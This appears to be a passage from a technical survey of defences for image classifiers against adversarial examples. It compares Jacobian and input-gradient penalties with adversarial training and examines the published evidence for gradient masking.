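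The method changes the model's predictions by changing how the model learns. At each training step, it perturbs the images with an attack such as PGD and measures how strongly each feature channel (one of the parallel maps that a layer computes) affects the loss. It blends the features of the clean and perturbed images, reduces the gradients that flow through sensitive channels, and then updates the weights. The resulting ResNet-18 has different weights and slightly lower accuracy on clean images. The gradient reduction happens during training, so it does not by itself hide the finished network's gradients from an attacker. Qassim and colleagues make this point when they distinguish the method from gradient masking. However, they do not describe a separate test-time procedure, so it is unclear whether any of the feature smoothing remains active when the network classifies a new image.

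The description of the central step is also inconsistent. One equation multiplies each channel's gradient by 1 − λ, where λ grows with the channel's sensitivity, so the most sensitive channels receive the smallest updates. A later update rule multiplies by λ instead, which would give those channels the largest updates.

In the abstract, Qassim and colleagues report that accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 20-step PGD rose from 42.8% to 71.4%, with a loss of only 0.4 points on clean images. The 71.4% appears again in the results, at a limit of 8/255, but the 42.8% does not. It is too high for an undefended network, whose accuracy under this attack is usually close to zero. It also does not match the comparison methods, since standard adversarial training reached 52.1% and the best alternative reached 60.9%. The gain over the best alternative is 10.5 points, and the larger gain of 28.6 points is unexplained.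 Other figures also conflict. Accuracy under FGSM is 84.7% in the abstract but 76.4% in the results, and the abstract gives scores for an ImageNet subset that is not mentioned in the results. The listed settings are for 100 epochs of training, but the 71.4% comes from epoch 1,000, and accuracy at epoch 100 was 62.4%.

If 71.4% were the true robust accuracy, it would be remarkable for a network of this size. *Busting the Paper Ballot* cites 70.69% as a recent state-of-the-art result on CIFAR-10. Such a result needs much stronger evidence than Qassim and colleagues give. They tested only FGSM, PGD with 10 and 20 steps, and BIM, a close relative of PGD, all of which follow the loss gradient. They report no tests with AutoAttack, Carlini-Wagner or other margin-based attacks, transferred examples, gradient-free attacks or attacks adapted to the defence, although they present the method as a defence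 against gradient-free attacks too and credit a rival defence, ShieldNet, with having been tested against AutoAttack.

These gaps do not establish masking. PGD lowered accuracy more than FGSM did, as it should on a model with usable gradients. Accuracy was 0.2 points higher under 20 steps of PGD than under 10, but a difference that small could easily be noise. Qassim and colleagues found that the loss gradients became more stable during training, which is as consistent with an overconfident network as with a smoother one. AutoAttack would help to distinguish these possibilities. Until someone runs it on the trained network, 71.4% is an upper limit on robust accuracy, and the true figure could be close to that or far lower.

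## Penalising the Jacobian of the outputs in small image classifiers

A wrapper that hides gradients leaves the classifier as it was, whereas a Jacobian penalty changes it during training. The usual penalty is the squared Frobenius norm, the sum of the squares of all the entries of the Jacobian J:

L + (λ/2)‖J(x)‖_F², with ‖J(x)‖_F² = Σᵢ Σₖ (∂zᵢ/∂xₖ)²

λ sets the trade-off between a lower loss and outputs that change less as the input changes. The trainer computes the penalty at the training images and averages it over each batch.

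Penalising a network's derivatives with respect to its input predates research on adversarial examples. Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019), in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, trace the idea to double backpropagation, which Drucker and LeCun introduced in 1991 to improve accuracy on new data. Their method penalises the slope of the loss, differentiating first with respect to the input to find the slope and then with respect to the weights to reduce it. Penalties on the Jacobian of a network's outputs came with contractive autoencoders, which Martnishn (2026), in *DREG*, credits with the Frobenius version. An autoencoder compresses its input into a short code, and the penalty stops small changes in the input from altering the code much. In 2014, Gu and Rigazio proposed the full Jacobian penalty as a defence against attacks, but they thought it required too much computation and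 penalised each layer separately instead.

Jakubovitz and Giryes (2018), in *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization*, give the main argument for the penalty. The L2 distance to a decision boundary is roughly the margin divided by the length of its gradient, and that length is at most √2‖J‖_F. To first order, therefore,

distance to the nearest error ≥ min over wrong classes j of (z_c − z_j) / (√2‖J‖_F)

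The penalty reduces the denominator, while cross-entropy rewards a large numerator. Jakubovitz and Giryes expect the combination to push the boundary away from the image. But the penalty also pushes the numerator down, because the easiest way to flatten the logits is to make them all smaller.

### How the penalty can fall without a gain in robustness

Halving every logit divides the squared Frobenius norm by four but, like any uniform rescaling, leaves every decision boundary in place.

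A network can reduce the Jacobian penalty by shrinking its logits, which leaves the decision boundaries where they were, and cross-entropy does little to prevent this. Hoffman and colleagues trained a network without regularisation on MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, and measured an average Jacobian norm of 32.9. With their usual λ of 0.01, the penalty for that norm is 0.005 × 32.9², or 5.4. Suppose the network gives the true digit a lead of 10 logits over each of the other nine, so that its cross-entropy is 0.0004. Halving the logits raises the cross-entropy to 0.06 but cuts the penalty to 1.4, so the total falls by about 4. On these numbers, the total keeps falling until the logits are about 0.3 times their original size and the norm is about 10. The network that Hoffman and colleagues trained with the penalty had a norm of only 1.1, so training probably changed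 the shape of the function as well as its scale.

A penalty on the Jacobian of the probabilities has the opposite weakness, because greater confidence alone can reduce it. With two classes and a logit margin m, the gradient of the true class's probability p is p(1 − p)∇ₓm. At a margin of 10, p(1 − p) is 4.5 × 10⁻⁵. Doubling the logits doubles ∇ₓm but reduces p(1 − p) to 2.1 × 10⁻⁹, so the probability Jacobian shrinks about 11,000-fold. A penalty on the logit Jacobian discourages large logits, which reduces the risk of masking through overconfidence, as in the ballot classifiers.

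Jakubovitz and Giryes penalise the Jacobian of the logits, as do Hoffman and colleagues. *Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models* (Varga, Csiszárik and Zombori, 2017) gave earlier evidence for that choice. In models trained on 2,000 MNIST images, penalising the Jacobian of the logits gave somewhat better accuracy on clean images than penalising the Jacobian of the probabilities, but the two were not compared for robustness.

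### A penalty applied after ordinary training

Jakubovitz and Giryes first train a network without the penalty and then continue training with it. This lets them start from an existing network, and on MNIST it worked slightly better than using the penalty from the beginning. They tested small convolutional networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which has photographs the same size as CIFAR-10's but in 100 classes.

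The main attack was DeepFool, which treats the decision boundaries as flat, steps towards the nearest one, and repeats until the prediction changes. The table gives the L2 length of the resulting change as a percentage of the image's length, averaged over images, so a larger number means that DeepFool needed a larger change. The cross-Lipschitz penalty, a competing method, penalises the differences between the rows of J.

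| Training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 20.67 | 1.21 | 0.61 |
| Adversarial training | 22.38 | 1.23 | 1.23 |
| Penalty on the loss gradient | 23.43 | 1.43 | 0.76 |
| Cross-Lipschitz penalty | 29.03 | 2.08 | not run |
| Jacobian penalty | 34.24 | 3.42 | 1.55 |
| Jacobian penalty and adversarial training | 36.29 | 6.03 | 3.34 |

On CIFAR-10, the Jacobian penalty nearly tripled the distance, and adding adversarial training raised it to five times that of the undefended network. Clean accuracy changed little, from 88.79% without a defence to 89.16% with the penalty and 88.49% with both. For a CIFAR-10 image whose pixel values have a root mean square of 0.5, the distances correspond to L2 changes of about 0.34 without a defence, 0.95 with the penalty and 1.67 with both.

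Jakubovitz and Giryes compared the Jacobian penalty with a form of adversarial training much weaker than the PGD training that later became standard. They mixed DeepFool examples into the training batches. On MNIST, when these examples made up half of each batch, the distance fell to 18.74%, below that of the undefended network. Their finding that the Jacobian penalty generally beats adversarial training applies only to this weaker form.

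The gap between the Jacobian and cross-Lipschitz penalties is also hard to interpret. Adding the same function to every logit does not change the predicted probabilities, so a network trained with the Jacobian penalty can subtract the average logit without raising its loss. The rows of J then sum to zero, and for K classes the cross-Lipschitz penalty equals 2K times the squared Frobenius norm. The two penalties differ only in strength and in the square root that Jakubovitz and Giryes take of the summed Jacobian penalty, so some of the gap may come from tuning.

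On MNIST, the penalty appears to have shrunk the margins as well as the Jacobian. It reduced the average Jacobian norm from 0.14 to 0.0315, a factor of 4.4, but the DeepFool distance grew by a factor of only 1.7. If the margins had stayed the same, the first-order estimate would have predicted a much larger gain. On CIFAR-10, strengthening the penalty increased the distance to 4.83% at λ = 2, but raising λ to 5 reduced it to 4.60% and lowered clean accuracy from 86.30% to 81.46%.

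Results were less uniform under two other attacks. Under FGSM, the Jacobian penalty kept higher accuracy than the rival methods on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and combining it with adversarial training did better still. The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) changes one pixel at a time, choosing the pixel with the most influence on the prediction. Against JSMA, the Jacobian penalty was the best method on CIFAR-10 but did worse than penalising the loss gradient on MNIST. Jakubovitz and Giryes attribute this to the L2 norm. Changing each of n pixels by an amount A produces a perturbation of L2 length √n|A|, so a defence tuned to L2 distance works better against many small changes than against a few large ones.

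All three attacks use the network's derivatives. If those derivatives were misleading, DeepFool would take a longer route to the boundary and report a larger distance, making the network look more robust than it is. DeepFool works on the logits, though, so it still works when the softmax saturates. Jakubovitz and Giryes did not run PGD, which they cite, or any gradient-free attack.

### Estimating the penalty from one random direction

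Computing the whole Jacobian takes one backward pass for each class, which means 1,000 passes on ImageNet. Hoffman and colleagues replace these with a random estimate. They draw a vector v uniformly from the unit sphere in the C-dimensional space of logits and form the single number vᵀz. One backward pass gives the gradient of that number with respect to the pixels, which is vᵀJ. Averaged over all directions, the matrix vvᵀ equals the identity divided by C, so

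‖J‖_F² = C · E‖vᵀJ‖²

If a network with two inputs and two logits has the Jacobian J = diag(3, 1), the squared Frobenius norm of J is 9 + 1 = 10. The spectral norm, which is the greatest stretch in any direction, is 3, and its square is 9. For a unit vector v = (cos t, sin t), ‖vᵀJ‖² = 9cos²t + sin²t, which averages 5 over all angles. Multiplying this average by the number of logits, C = 2, gives the squared Frobenius norm of 10. One displayed formula in the paper omits the factor C, although the algorithm includes it.

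In this example, a single draw can give anything from 2 to 18, with a standard deviation of 5.7. Hoffman and colleagues prove that for any J the variance of one draw, divided by the square of its mean, is at most 2(C − 1)/(C + 2). With ten classes, the standard deviation is therefore at most about 1.2 times the mean, and averaging over a batch of 100 similar images reduces this bound to about 12% of the mean. On MNIST, training with one draw per image produced almost the same accuracy and Jacobian norm as the exact penalty. Training with the penalty took about 1.3 times as much computation on MNIST and about twice as much for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Varga and colleagues had used the same projection earlier, without analysing its error.

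The Jacobian penalty reduced the norm from 32.9 to 1.1 on MNIST with no loss of accuracy. For a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, it reduced the norm from 115.1 to 4.0, while accuracy fell from 76.8% to 75.4%. Weight decay, the standard penalty on large weights, reduced the MNIST norm to 4.6 by itself. Few people would call weight decay a defence against attacks, so a sevenfold reduction in the norm is weak evidence of robustness.

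Hoffman and colleagues tested robustness by measuring how far an attack had to move each image before the prediction changed, and they present most of the results as curves. The outcome varied by attack:

- Under random noise, the Jacobian penalty was the most effective regulariser on MNIST and also helped on CIFAR-10. It made no visible difference on ImageNet.
- Under PGD with steps of 1/255, it beat their adversarial training on MNIST. On CIFAR-10 the results were mixed at high error rates when they combined the two.
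- Under the Carlini-Wagner attack, it improved robustness on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and in a preliminary single run on ImageNet.

They say the penalty can typically double the distance an attack needs without much loss of clean accuracy. That is useful, but far smaller than the reduction in the Jacobian norm. Their adversarial training was again a weak baseline, because it used FGSM with a random perturbation limit of at most 0.01 (about 2.5/255), whereas the PGD test on MNIST allowed changes of 32/255.

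There is little sign of masking in these tests. Carlini-Wagner needed the smallest changes, followed by PGD, FGSM and random noise, which is the expected order when gradients are usable. However, beyond some distance, Carlini-Wagner failed to fool ResNet-18 on a few images. Hoffman and colleagues had not tuned the attack for that network, which may fully explain the failures. They were also aware of the scaling problem, and tried defensive distillation, which trains the network with its logits divided by a temperature, here 100. The distilled network seemed robust when attacked at a temperature of 1, but it was fragile when they set the temperature back to 100.

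### A bound on the adversarial loss

Wu and Li (2024), in *Adversarially robust generalization theory via Jacobian regularization for deep neural networks*, connect the penalty to adversarial training by bounding the highest loss within the perturbation limit. Under an L2 attack the first-order rise in the loss, ε‖Jᵀ(p − y)‖₂, is at most ε√2‖J‖_F, because the vector p − y has length at most √2. Wu and Li then use the inequality a ≤ ½ + ½a² to obtain a squared norm. For cross-entropy and an L2 attack the result is

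highest loss ≲ L(x) + ε/2 + ε‖J‖_F²

For an L-infinity attack it is

highest loss ≲ L(x) + ε‖J‖₁,₁

where ‖J‖₁,₁ is the sum of the absolute values of all the entries. The Frobenius norm thus suits L2 limits, and the sum of absolute values suits L-infinity limits.

The sign ≲ marks the main assumption, that the loss is linear throughout the permitted region. If the loss curves upwards between the image and the edge of that region, the true maximum can exceed the bound. The bound can also be very loose. When Wu and Li trained a five-layer network on 1,000 MNIST images without regularisation, its mean squared Jacobian norm was 1,280. At ε = 0.5 the bound on the loss is therefore about 640, but the network still classified 69.2% of test images correctly under PGD.

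Because the full penalty may be too strong, Wu and Li multiply it by an adjustable weight. In their L2 experiments, this made the penalty 5 to 50 times weaker than the theorem requires, so the loss they minimised was no longer guaranteed to be an upper bound, even to first order. In their plots, the minimised loss stayed above the loss under PGD, but PGD may miss the worst perturbation, so these plots can't confirm that the bound holds.

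The table shows their test results in per cent under 20-step PGD. The strength is the product of the adjustable weight and ε.

| Attack and limit | Strength | Jacobian norm | Clean | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2, 0.5 | 0 | 1,280 | 89.5 | 69.2 |
| L2, 0.5 | 0.01 | 10.3 | 93.3 | 86.7 |
| L2, 0.5 | 0.1 | 3.1 | 93.6 | 87.6 |
| L-infinity, 0.03 | 0 | 2,289 | 89.5 | 70.3 |
| L-infinity, 0.03 | 0.001 | 138.9 | 92.7 | 87.2 |
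| L-infinity, 0.03 | 0.005 | 76.7 | 92.8 | 88.7 |

The L2 rows give the squared Frobenius norm and the L-infinity rows give the sum of absolute values. The first increase in the penalty raised robust accuracy by about 17 points in each case, though about 3 or 4 of those points may reflect better clean accuracy. The second increase cut the squared L2 norm by another factor of 3.3 but raised robust accuracy by only 0.9 points, so here too the slopes fell much faster than robustness rose.

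Wu and Li also prove an upper bound on how much the regularised loss on new images can exceed the regularised loss on the training images. The bound grows with the Jacobian norm. This result supports the idea that a penalty at the training points also helps elsewhere, but the bound is too large to be of much numerical use. It contains the factor √(P/n), where P is the number of weights and n is the number of training images. That factor is about 10 for their network, and the theorem multiplies it by 12 and by further terms.

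### A defence designed to frustrate gradient attacks

Fidel, Bitton and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness via Stochastic Regularization of Neural Activation Sensitivity*, used the Jacobian penalty of Hoffman and colleagues to move the decision boundary and added a second term. This term penalises changes in the logits and internal activations between each training image and a few random points at a fixed L2 distance from it. They expected it to make the logits almost constant around each image and bring the loss gradients close to zero, which would make it harder for optimisation-based attacks to find adversarial examples.

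An explicit aim of removing gradients invites gradient masking. Random points are also a poor guide to the direction that an attack would choose.

They tested the Jacobian penalty by itself against a wider range of attacks than earlier papers had used. They retrained a VGG19 network on CIFAR-10 with each term separately and with both. The attacks included HopSkipJump, which uses only the model's decisions, and PGD examples built on the undefended network and transferred to the others. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent at L2 limits of 3 and 10.

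| Attack | Undefended | Jacobian penalty | Random-point penalty | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner | 4 / 4 | 40 / 10 | 69 / 69 | 64 / 63 |
| PGD | 29 / 20 | 41 / 7 | 83 / 79 | 73 / 67 |
| Transferred PGD | 29 / 20 | 80 / 60 | 32 / 21 | 53 / 22 |
| HopSkipJump | 52 / 44 | 85 / 58 | 43 / 29 | 77 / 68 |

The network trained with both terms kept 67% accuracy under white-box PGD at a limit of 10 but only 22% under examples built on a different network, which is a clear sign of gradient masking. Raising the limit from 3 to 10 also barely made the Carlini-Wagner attack more effective. The 22% result contradicts Fidel and colleagues' conclusion that transferred attacks do not work against their models.

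The random-point penalty shows the same failure more clearly. White-box PGD left 83% accuracy at a limit of 3, while transferred PGD left 32% and HopSkipJump 43%. With the Jacobian penalty alone, white-box attacks were far more effective than transferred examples or HopSkipJump, as they should be. PGD with a larger limit reduced accuracy to 7%.

Fidel and colleagues also ran two attacks adapted to their combined defence. One restarted Carlini-Wagner up to 400 times from random points near the image to escape flat regions. The other averaged the gradient over ten random points to smooth out noise. Neither had much effect. The averaging used a radius of only 0.01, while the training term had flattened the network at a distance of 3, so all ten points probably lay in the same flat region. A stronger attack could start from an adversarial example transferred from another model, which often already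 crosses the decision boundary, and then reduce its distance from the original image.

The remaining attacks also had weaknesses. HopSkipJump left 44% accuracy on the undefended network at a limit of 10, where Carlini-Wagner left 4%, so its high scores against the Jacobian penalty are little evidence of robustness. A stricter version of Carlini-Wagner, which had to give the wrong class a lead of 5 logits, left the Jacobian-penalised network with 82% accuracy at a limit of 3, compared with 40% for the ordinary version. The requirement made almost no difference on the undefended network. Smaller logits in the penalised network would explain this, because they make a lead of 5 harder to reach. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a limit of 3 is six times the 0.5 that CIFAR-10 evaluations commonly use, and 40% robust accuracy would be very surprising for such a light defence. Either the pixel scale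 was different or the attacks were too weak.

AutoAttack would be a better test, but it did not exist when Jakubovitz and Giryes or Hoffman and colleagues published their papers, and neither Fidel and colleagues nor Wu and Li used it. The evidence for a plain logit penalty therefore comes mainly from DeepFool, PGD and Carlini-Wagner. Results from these attacks suggest that the penalty produces a real but modest increase in the distance to the decision boundary, but they give only upper limits on robustness.

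### Penalties on separate layers

Some researchers still penalise layers separately. In Martnishn's method, called DREG, the penalty for a network with L layers is

(1/L) Σ_ℓ Σᵢ φ′(zᵢ)² ‖Wᵢ‖₂²

where zᵢ is the input to unit i of layer ℓ, φ′ is the slope of that unit's activation function, and Wᵢ is its row of weights. The inner sum is the squared Frobenius norm of the layer's own Jacobian. It needs no extra backward pass to compute.

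A layer-wise penalty can be reduced without changing the network's behaviour. Suppose two layers are joined by ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. If the squared Jacobian norms of the layers are 100 and 1, their average is 50.5. Dividing the first layer's weights and biases by √10 and multiplying the second layer's weights by √10 makes both squared norms 10, which lowers the average to 10. The network's outputs and input-output Jacobian stay the same.

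Jakubovitz and Giryes found that the penalty was less effective when applied to the Jacobian of an earlier layer's outputs. On MNIST, the DeepFool distance fell from 34.24% with the penalty on the logits to 28.16% one layer earlier and 23.19% two layers earlier. They suggest that the later layers, which were not penalised, compensated for the penalty.

Martnishn compared DREG with four other regularisers and with no regularisation in 960 training runs, using fully connected networks on image, text, tabular and heart-signal data. DREG had the highest average accuracy, 76.70% against 76.27% without regularisation. On the noisier datasets it reached 75.19%, slightly below the 75.30% of spectral normalisation, which limits how much each layer's weight matrix can stretch its input. The differences between DREG and the two closest methods, dropout and spectral normalisation, were not statistically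 significant. The image tests used MNIST with noise in the form of wrong training labels, not altered pixels. Martnishn ran no adversarial attacks and warns against extending the results to adversarial perturbations without further tests.

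## Penalising the gradient of the loss

The Jacobian has one row for each class, but ordinary training already combines the rows into one vector, the loss gradient ∇ₓL = Jᵀ(p − y). A gradient-norm penalty acts on that vector alone:

L + λ‖∇ₓL‖²

One backward pass computes the exact gradient of the loss with respect to the input, regardless of the number of classes. But training also requires differentiating the penalty with respect to the weights, which is the second step of double backpropagation.

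The penalty can be derived as an approximation to adversarial training. *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples* (2015) replaces the loss at the worst perturbed input with a first-order approximation. The resulting penalty is the dual norm of the loss gradient, which is the L1 norm for an L-infinity attack and the L2 norm for an L2 attack. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that, to first order, averaging the loss on each clean image with the loss on an attacked copy gives L + (ε/2)‖∇ₓL‖_q, where ε is the attack size and q denotes the dual norm. The penalty therefore approximates adversarial training wherever the loss is nearly linear out to distance ε.

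### Confident images escape the penalty

The factor p − y is close to zero on images that the network classifies correctly and confidently, so the penalty can be tiny even where the decision boundary is close. Suppose a two-class network has a margin of 10 logits on an image, and the gradient of the margin has an L1 norm of 1,000. The decision boundary is then about 0.01 away, or 2.6/255. The loss gradient is smaller by a factor of 1 + e¹⁰, about 22,000, so its L1 norm is 0.045. To first order, an attack at 8/255 would raise the loss by 0.0014. But if the margin falls linearly, the same attack lowers it by 31 logits and the loss rises to about 21.

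The penalty thus acts mainly on images that the network misclassifies or is unsure about. The network can reduce the penalty on other images by becoming more confident, a shortcut that a penalty on the logit Jacobian discourages.

### Transferred attacks and readable gradients

In *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017) added the squared L2 norm of the loss gradient to the cross-entropy. They trained small convolutional networks on MNIST, SVHN (house numbers from street photographs) and notMNIST (letters in many typefaces). Each training step took slightly more than twice as long as usual, compared with about three times as long for their adversarial training.

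They also tried a version that avoids the fading factor. It penalises the gradient of a cross-entropy whose target is 1/K for each of the K classes, so p − y becomes p − 1/K, which still has a length of 0.95 when a ten-class network is fully confident. This version did slightly worse against FGSM than the ordinary penalty and sometimes destabilised training, so the fading may matter less than one would expect from the arithmetic, at least under a one-step attack.

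For the main test, Ross and Doshi-Velez built FGSM examples against four networks (undefended, distilled, adversarially trained and penalised), ran each set on all four and plotted the accuracies as curves. The penalised network resisted examples built on the others. Adversarial training with FGSM at a limit of 0.3 sometimes did slightly better up to that limit, and the penalty generally did better beyond it. But they write that penalised models "seem vulnerable to white-box attacks", in which the examples are built on the network under attack. Their conclusion that the penalty protects at least as well as adversarial training therefore depends on attackers lacking access to the model. They also chose λ for accuracy on transferred FGSM examples, which favoured the penalty in this test.

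The failure against white-box attacks at least suggests that the network's gradients are usable. The distilled network shows the opposite pattern. On MNIST and notMNIST, its gradients underflowed and FGSM returned the images unchanged, but examples built on other networks fooled it. A targeted version of FGSM (TGSM) also fooled it, because TGSM lowers the loss for a chosen wrong class and so avoids the underflow.

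*Adversarially Robust Training through Structured Gradient Regularization* (2018) reports figures for the same comparison, using PGD on MNIST at 32/255. A network with a gradient-norm penalty kept 88.9% accuracy on examples built against itself and between 96.3% and 98.9% on examples built against eight other networks. Under white-box attack, the undefended network kept 24.7% and a PGD-trained network 98.2%. The penalty gave considerable protection on this easy dataset without an obvious sign of masking, but less than adversarial training. The undefended network correctly classified 95.8% of the examples built against the penalised network, which limits another claim by Ross and Doshi-Velez, that such examples fool all other networks equally well. Their experiments used larger, single-step changes, which may explain the difference.

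To support their claim about interpretability, Ross and Doshi-Velez show pictures in which the gradients of penalised networks look smoother and follow the shapes of the digits more closely, though they say they cannot make quantitative claims about this. They also ran a pilot study in which 11 people each saw 30 adversarial images and named the most plausible labels. Every image had already fooled its network into choosing the attacker's target class. The table gives the percentage of these images that people also read as the target.

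| Network | MNIST, attacked with JSMA | SVHN, attacked with repeated TGSM |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 2.0 | 40.0 |
| Distilled | 0.0 | 1.7 |
| Penalised | 16.4 | 46.3 |

If people read an altered 0 as a 6, the attack has changed the digit itself, and the network's answer is hardly an error. This suggests that the penalised network forced the attacks to make more meaningful changes. However, a broader measure, which also counted second choices and images that people found unrecognisable, gave only weak evidence of a difference between the penalised and undefended networks (p-values of 0.07 and 0.08). The study used the equal-target penalty after a short training run and included no adversarially trained network.

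### Bounds for a single image

Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*, gave the penalty a firmer theoretical basis. Let ℓ(x) be the highest probability the network gives any wrong class minus the probability it gives the true class. The network is right when ℓ(x) is negative. Their first bound has the same form as Zhao's slope condition, except that L is the steepest slope of ℓ instead of the loss. In their L-infinity tests this bound was useless, because it allowed an error rate of 100% at every distance.

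Their tighter bound uses the slope at the image itself. Define ω(ε) as the largest amount by which ℓ can exceed the straight-line prediction, over all images and all changes of size up to ε. No change of size ε causes an error if

(−ℓ(x) − ω(ε)) / ‖∇ₓℓ(x)‖_q ≥ ε

Suppose the true class leads by 0.8, the gradient has norm 1, and ε is 0.5. If ω(ε) is 0.1, the left side is 0.7 and the image is safe. If ω(ε) is 0.4, the left side is 0.4 and the image is no longer guaranteed to be safe, even though the gradient is the same.

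L and ω(ε) are maxima over all possible inputs, which nobody can compute for a realistic network. Finlay and Oberman estimate them by sampling and fitting an extreme-value distribution, a method from the work behind CLEVER. As with CLEVER, the sample can miss rare, sharp rises in the loss, so they call their measured bounds heuristic. For their most heavily penalised CIFAR-10 network, the estimated upper bound on the error rate at 8/255 was 55.3%, but their attacks caused 58.7% errors. Attacks exceeded the bound in two other CIFAR-10 results.

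The gradient norm is squared because the attacker is assumed to face a penalty for distance instead of a fixed limit. If a change of length t incurs a penalty of t²/(2δ) and the loss has slope g, the attacker's best choice is t = δg, for a net gain of δg²/2. Curvature increases the coefficient of g². The proof requires a network and loss with continuous second derivatives, but the networks in the main experiments use ReLU units, whose slope jumps at zero.

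### One small step in place of double backpropagation

To cut the cost, Finlay and Oberman estimate the gradient norm from two values of the loss. They compute the loss gradient, scale it to a unit vector d, and treat d as a constant from then on. They then take a short step of length h along it:

‖∇ₓL‖₂² ≈ ((L(x + hd) − L(x)) / h)²

Ordinary backpropagation through the right-hand side gives the weight update, so the method needs no second derivatives. For the L1 norm, d is the sign of the gradient divided by √N, where N is the number of pixel values. The estimate is then the squared L1 norm divided by N, and λ can be rescaled to offset the factor of 1/N. The method was about 10% faster than double backpropagation on MNIST-sized networks and about 50% faster on CIFAR-10 networks.

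Finlay and Oberman argue that the error in this estimate is an advantage. If the loss curves upwards within the step, the estimate rises above the true slope, so training also penalises the curvature. However, this only controls curvature within the step. With their h = 0.01, on CIFAR-10 with pixel values from 0 to 1, the L1 version moves each pixel by about 0.00018, and a limit of 8/255 is 174 times larger. They did measure a straighter loss further out. At an L2 distance of 0.5, ω was 1.80 in the undefended network and 0.02 in both the heavily penalised network and one adversarially trained at 8/255. Those values also come from sampling.

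### Robust accuracy beside adversarial training

Finlay and Oberman attacked 1,000 images per dataset with PGD, Carlini-Wagner, the boundary attack and LogBarrier, which approaches an image from the far side of the decision boundary. For each image they kept the smallest successful change from any attack. The table shows percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a ResNeXt-34 under L-infinity limits, with the penalty on the squared L1 norm.

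| Training | Clean | 2/255 | 8/255 | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 95.6 | 29.2 | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| Adversarial training at 2/255 | 93.8 | 83.2 | 46.1 | 10.8 |
| Adversarial training at 8/255 | 83.7 | 77.1 | 54.0 | 12.1 |
| Penalty, λ = 0.1 | 93.6 | 75.1 | 29.6 | 5.2 |
| Penalty, λ = 1 | 91.0 | 81.5 | 41.3 | 5.2 |

The paper's text puts the advantage of adversarial training at about 5%. Under attacks of size 8/255, that matches the lead of the network trained at 2/255, but the network trained at 8/255 leads the best penalised network by 12.7 points. The penalised network has higher clean accuracy and needed less than half the training time, so it may be the better choice for some purposes. Under attacks of size 2/255, the best adversarially trained network leads by only 1.7 points.

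A widening gap is to be expected from a method that examines the loss only at or near the training images. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) found the same pattern with a regulariser for ReLU networks that takes no derivative with respect to the input. On MNIST, the regulariser matched 40-step PGD training up to a relative L2 change of 0.02. It fell behind at larger changes, which took the attack outside the region where the method's approximation holds.

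Under L2 attacks on CIFAR-10, the penalised network did better than both adversarially trained ones. The mean distance to an error was 0.81 with the L2 penalty and 0.74 with adversarial training at 8/255. This comparison favours the penalty, because the adversarial training used L-infinity attacks. The penalty also reduced clean accuracy to 79.7%.

On ImageNet, training a ResNet-50 with the penalty took about 33 hours on four consumer graphics cards, compared with 20 hours without it. Finlay and Oberman measured top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the true class is among the network's five highest scores. Stronger regularisation raised this accuracy from 9.8% to 47.2% at 2/255, but only from 1.1% to 4.1% at 8/255. The mean L2 distance to a top-5 error rose from 0.55 to 1.75. Spread evenly over the image, a change of 1.75 is about one pixel level per value. They had no adversarially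 trained ImageNet model for comparison because training took so long. The penalty is therefore practical at this scale, but the robustness it added was limited to very small changes.

### The evidence against masking

Finlay and Oberman say they showed that the penalty does not cause gradient masking, but their published results cover only some of the seven warning signs of masking.

| With usable gradients | Evidence for the penalised networks |
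|---|---|
| Iterative attacks beat one-step attacks | No one-step attack |
| White-box attacks beat black-box attacks | PGD found the smallest change on most images, but one of the other three attacks did on "a significant portion" |
| Gradient-based attacks beat gradient-free attacks | No separate result for the boundary attack |
| Unbounded attacks always succeed | No direct test, though a mean distance implies a success on every image |
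| More iterations help | No comparison |
| A larger limit helps | Errors rose from 18.5% at 2/255 to 58.7% at 8/255 |
| White-box attacks beat transferred attacks | No transferred attack |

Only the larger limit gives a clear pass. The cases where other attacks beat PGD are hard to interpret, since Carlini-Wagner also uses gradients and often beats PGD on sound models. Keeping the best attack for each image still made the reported accuracy less dependent on PGD, because an image counted as an error if the boundary attack succeeded where PGD failed. This safeguard is weaker for the L-infinity results because the boundary attack is designed to minimise L2 distance.

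They also applied randomised smoothing, which adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an image and takes the network's majority vote. The resulting robustness certificate depends only on predictions, so misleading gradients cannot inflate it. The penalised CIFAR-10 network reached 53% certified accuracy at an L2 distance of 0.25 and 37% at 0.5, compared with 10% and 8% for the undefended network. At distances of 1.0 and above, the penalised network reached 10%, the same as a classifier that gives every image the same label. The certificate covers the vote, but an attacker normally targets the plain network. The results are therefore good evidence that the penalty changed the function but weak evidence about the plain network's gradients.

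A fuller check need not take much computation. *Modeling Adversarial Noise for Adversarial Training* (2021), which proposes a different defence, reports 76.8% accuracy after one PGD step, 44.8% after 40 steps, 70.1% under transferred PGD, and zero when the attack can change the image almost without limit. Sampling 100,000 random points around each image still classified correctly after attack found no further errors. The defence passed these tests, but AutoAttack still reduced its accuracy to 39.4%.

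AutoAttack dates from 2020, so neither Ross and Doshi-Velez nor Finlay and Oberman could use it. Results for a related method, *SOAR* (2020), give reason for caution. SOAR penalises a second-order approximation of the loss under attack, and its networks did well against PGD but were vulnerable to AutoAttack. The paper suggests that the networks may have overfitted to attacks on the cross-entropy, or may partly mask their gradients. Masking could not explain all of the improvement, because some robustness remained at 8/255 under the black-box attacks Square Attack and SimBA.

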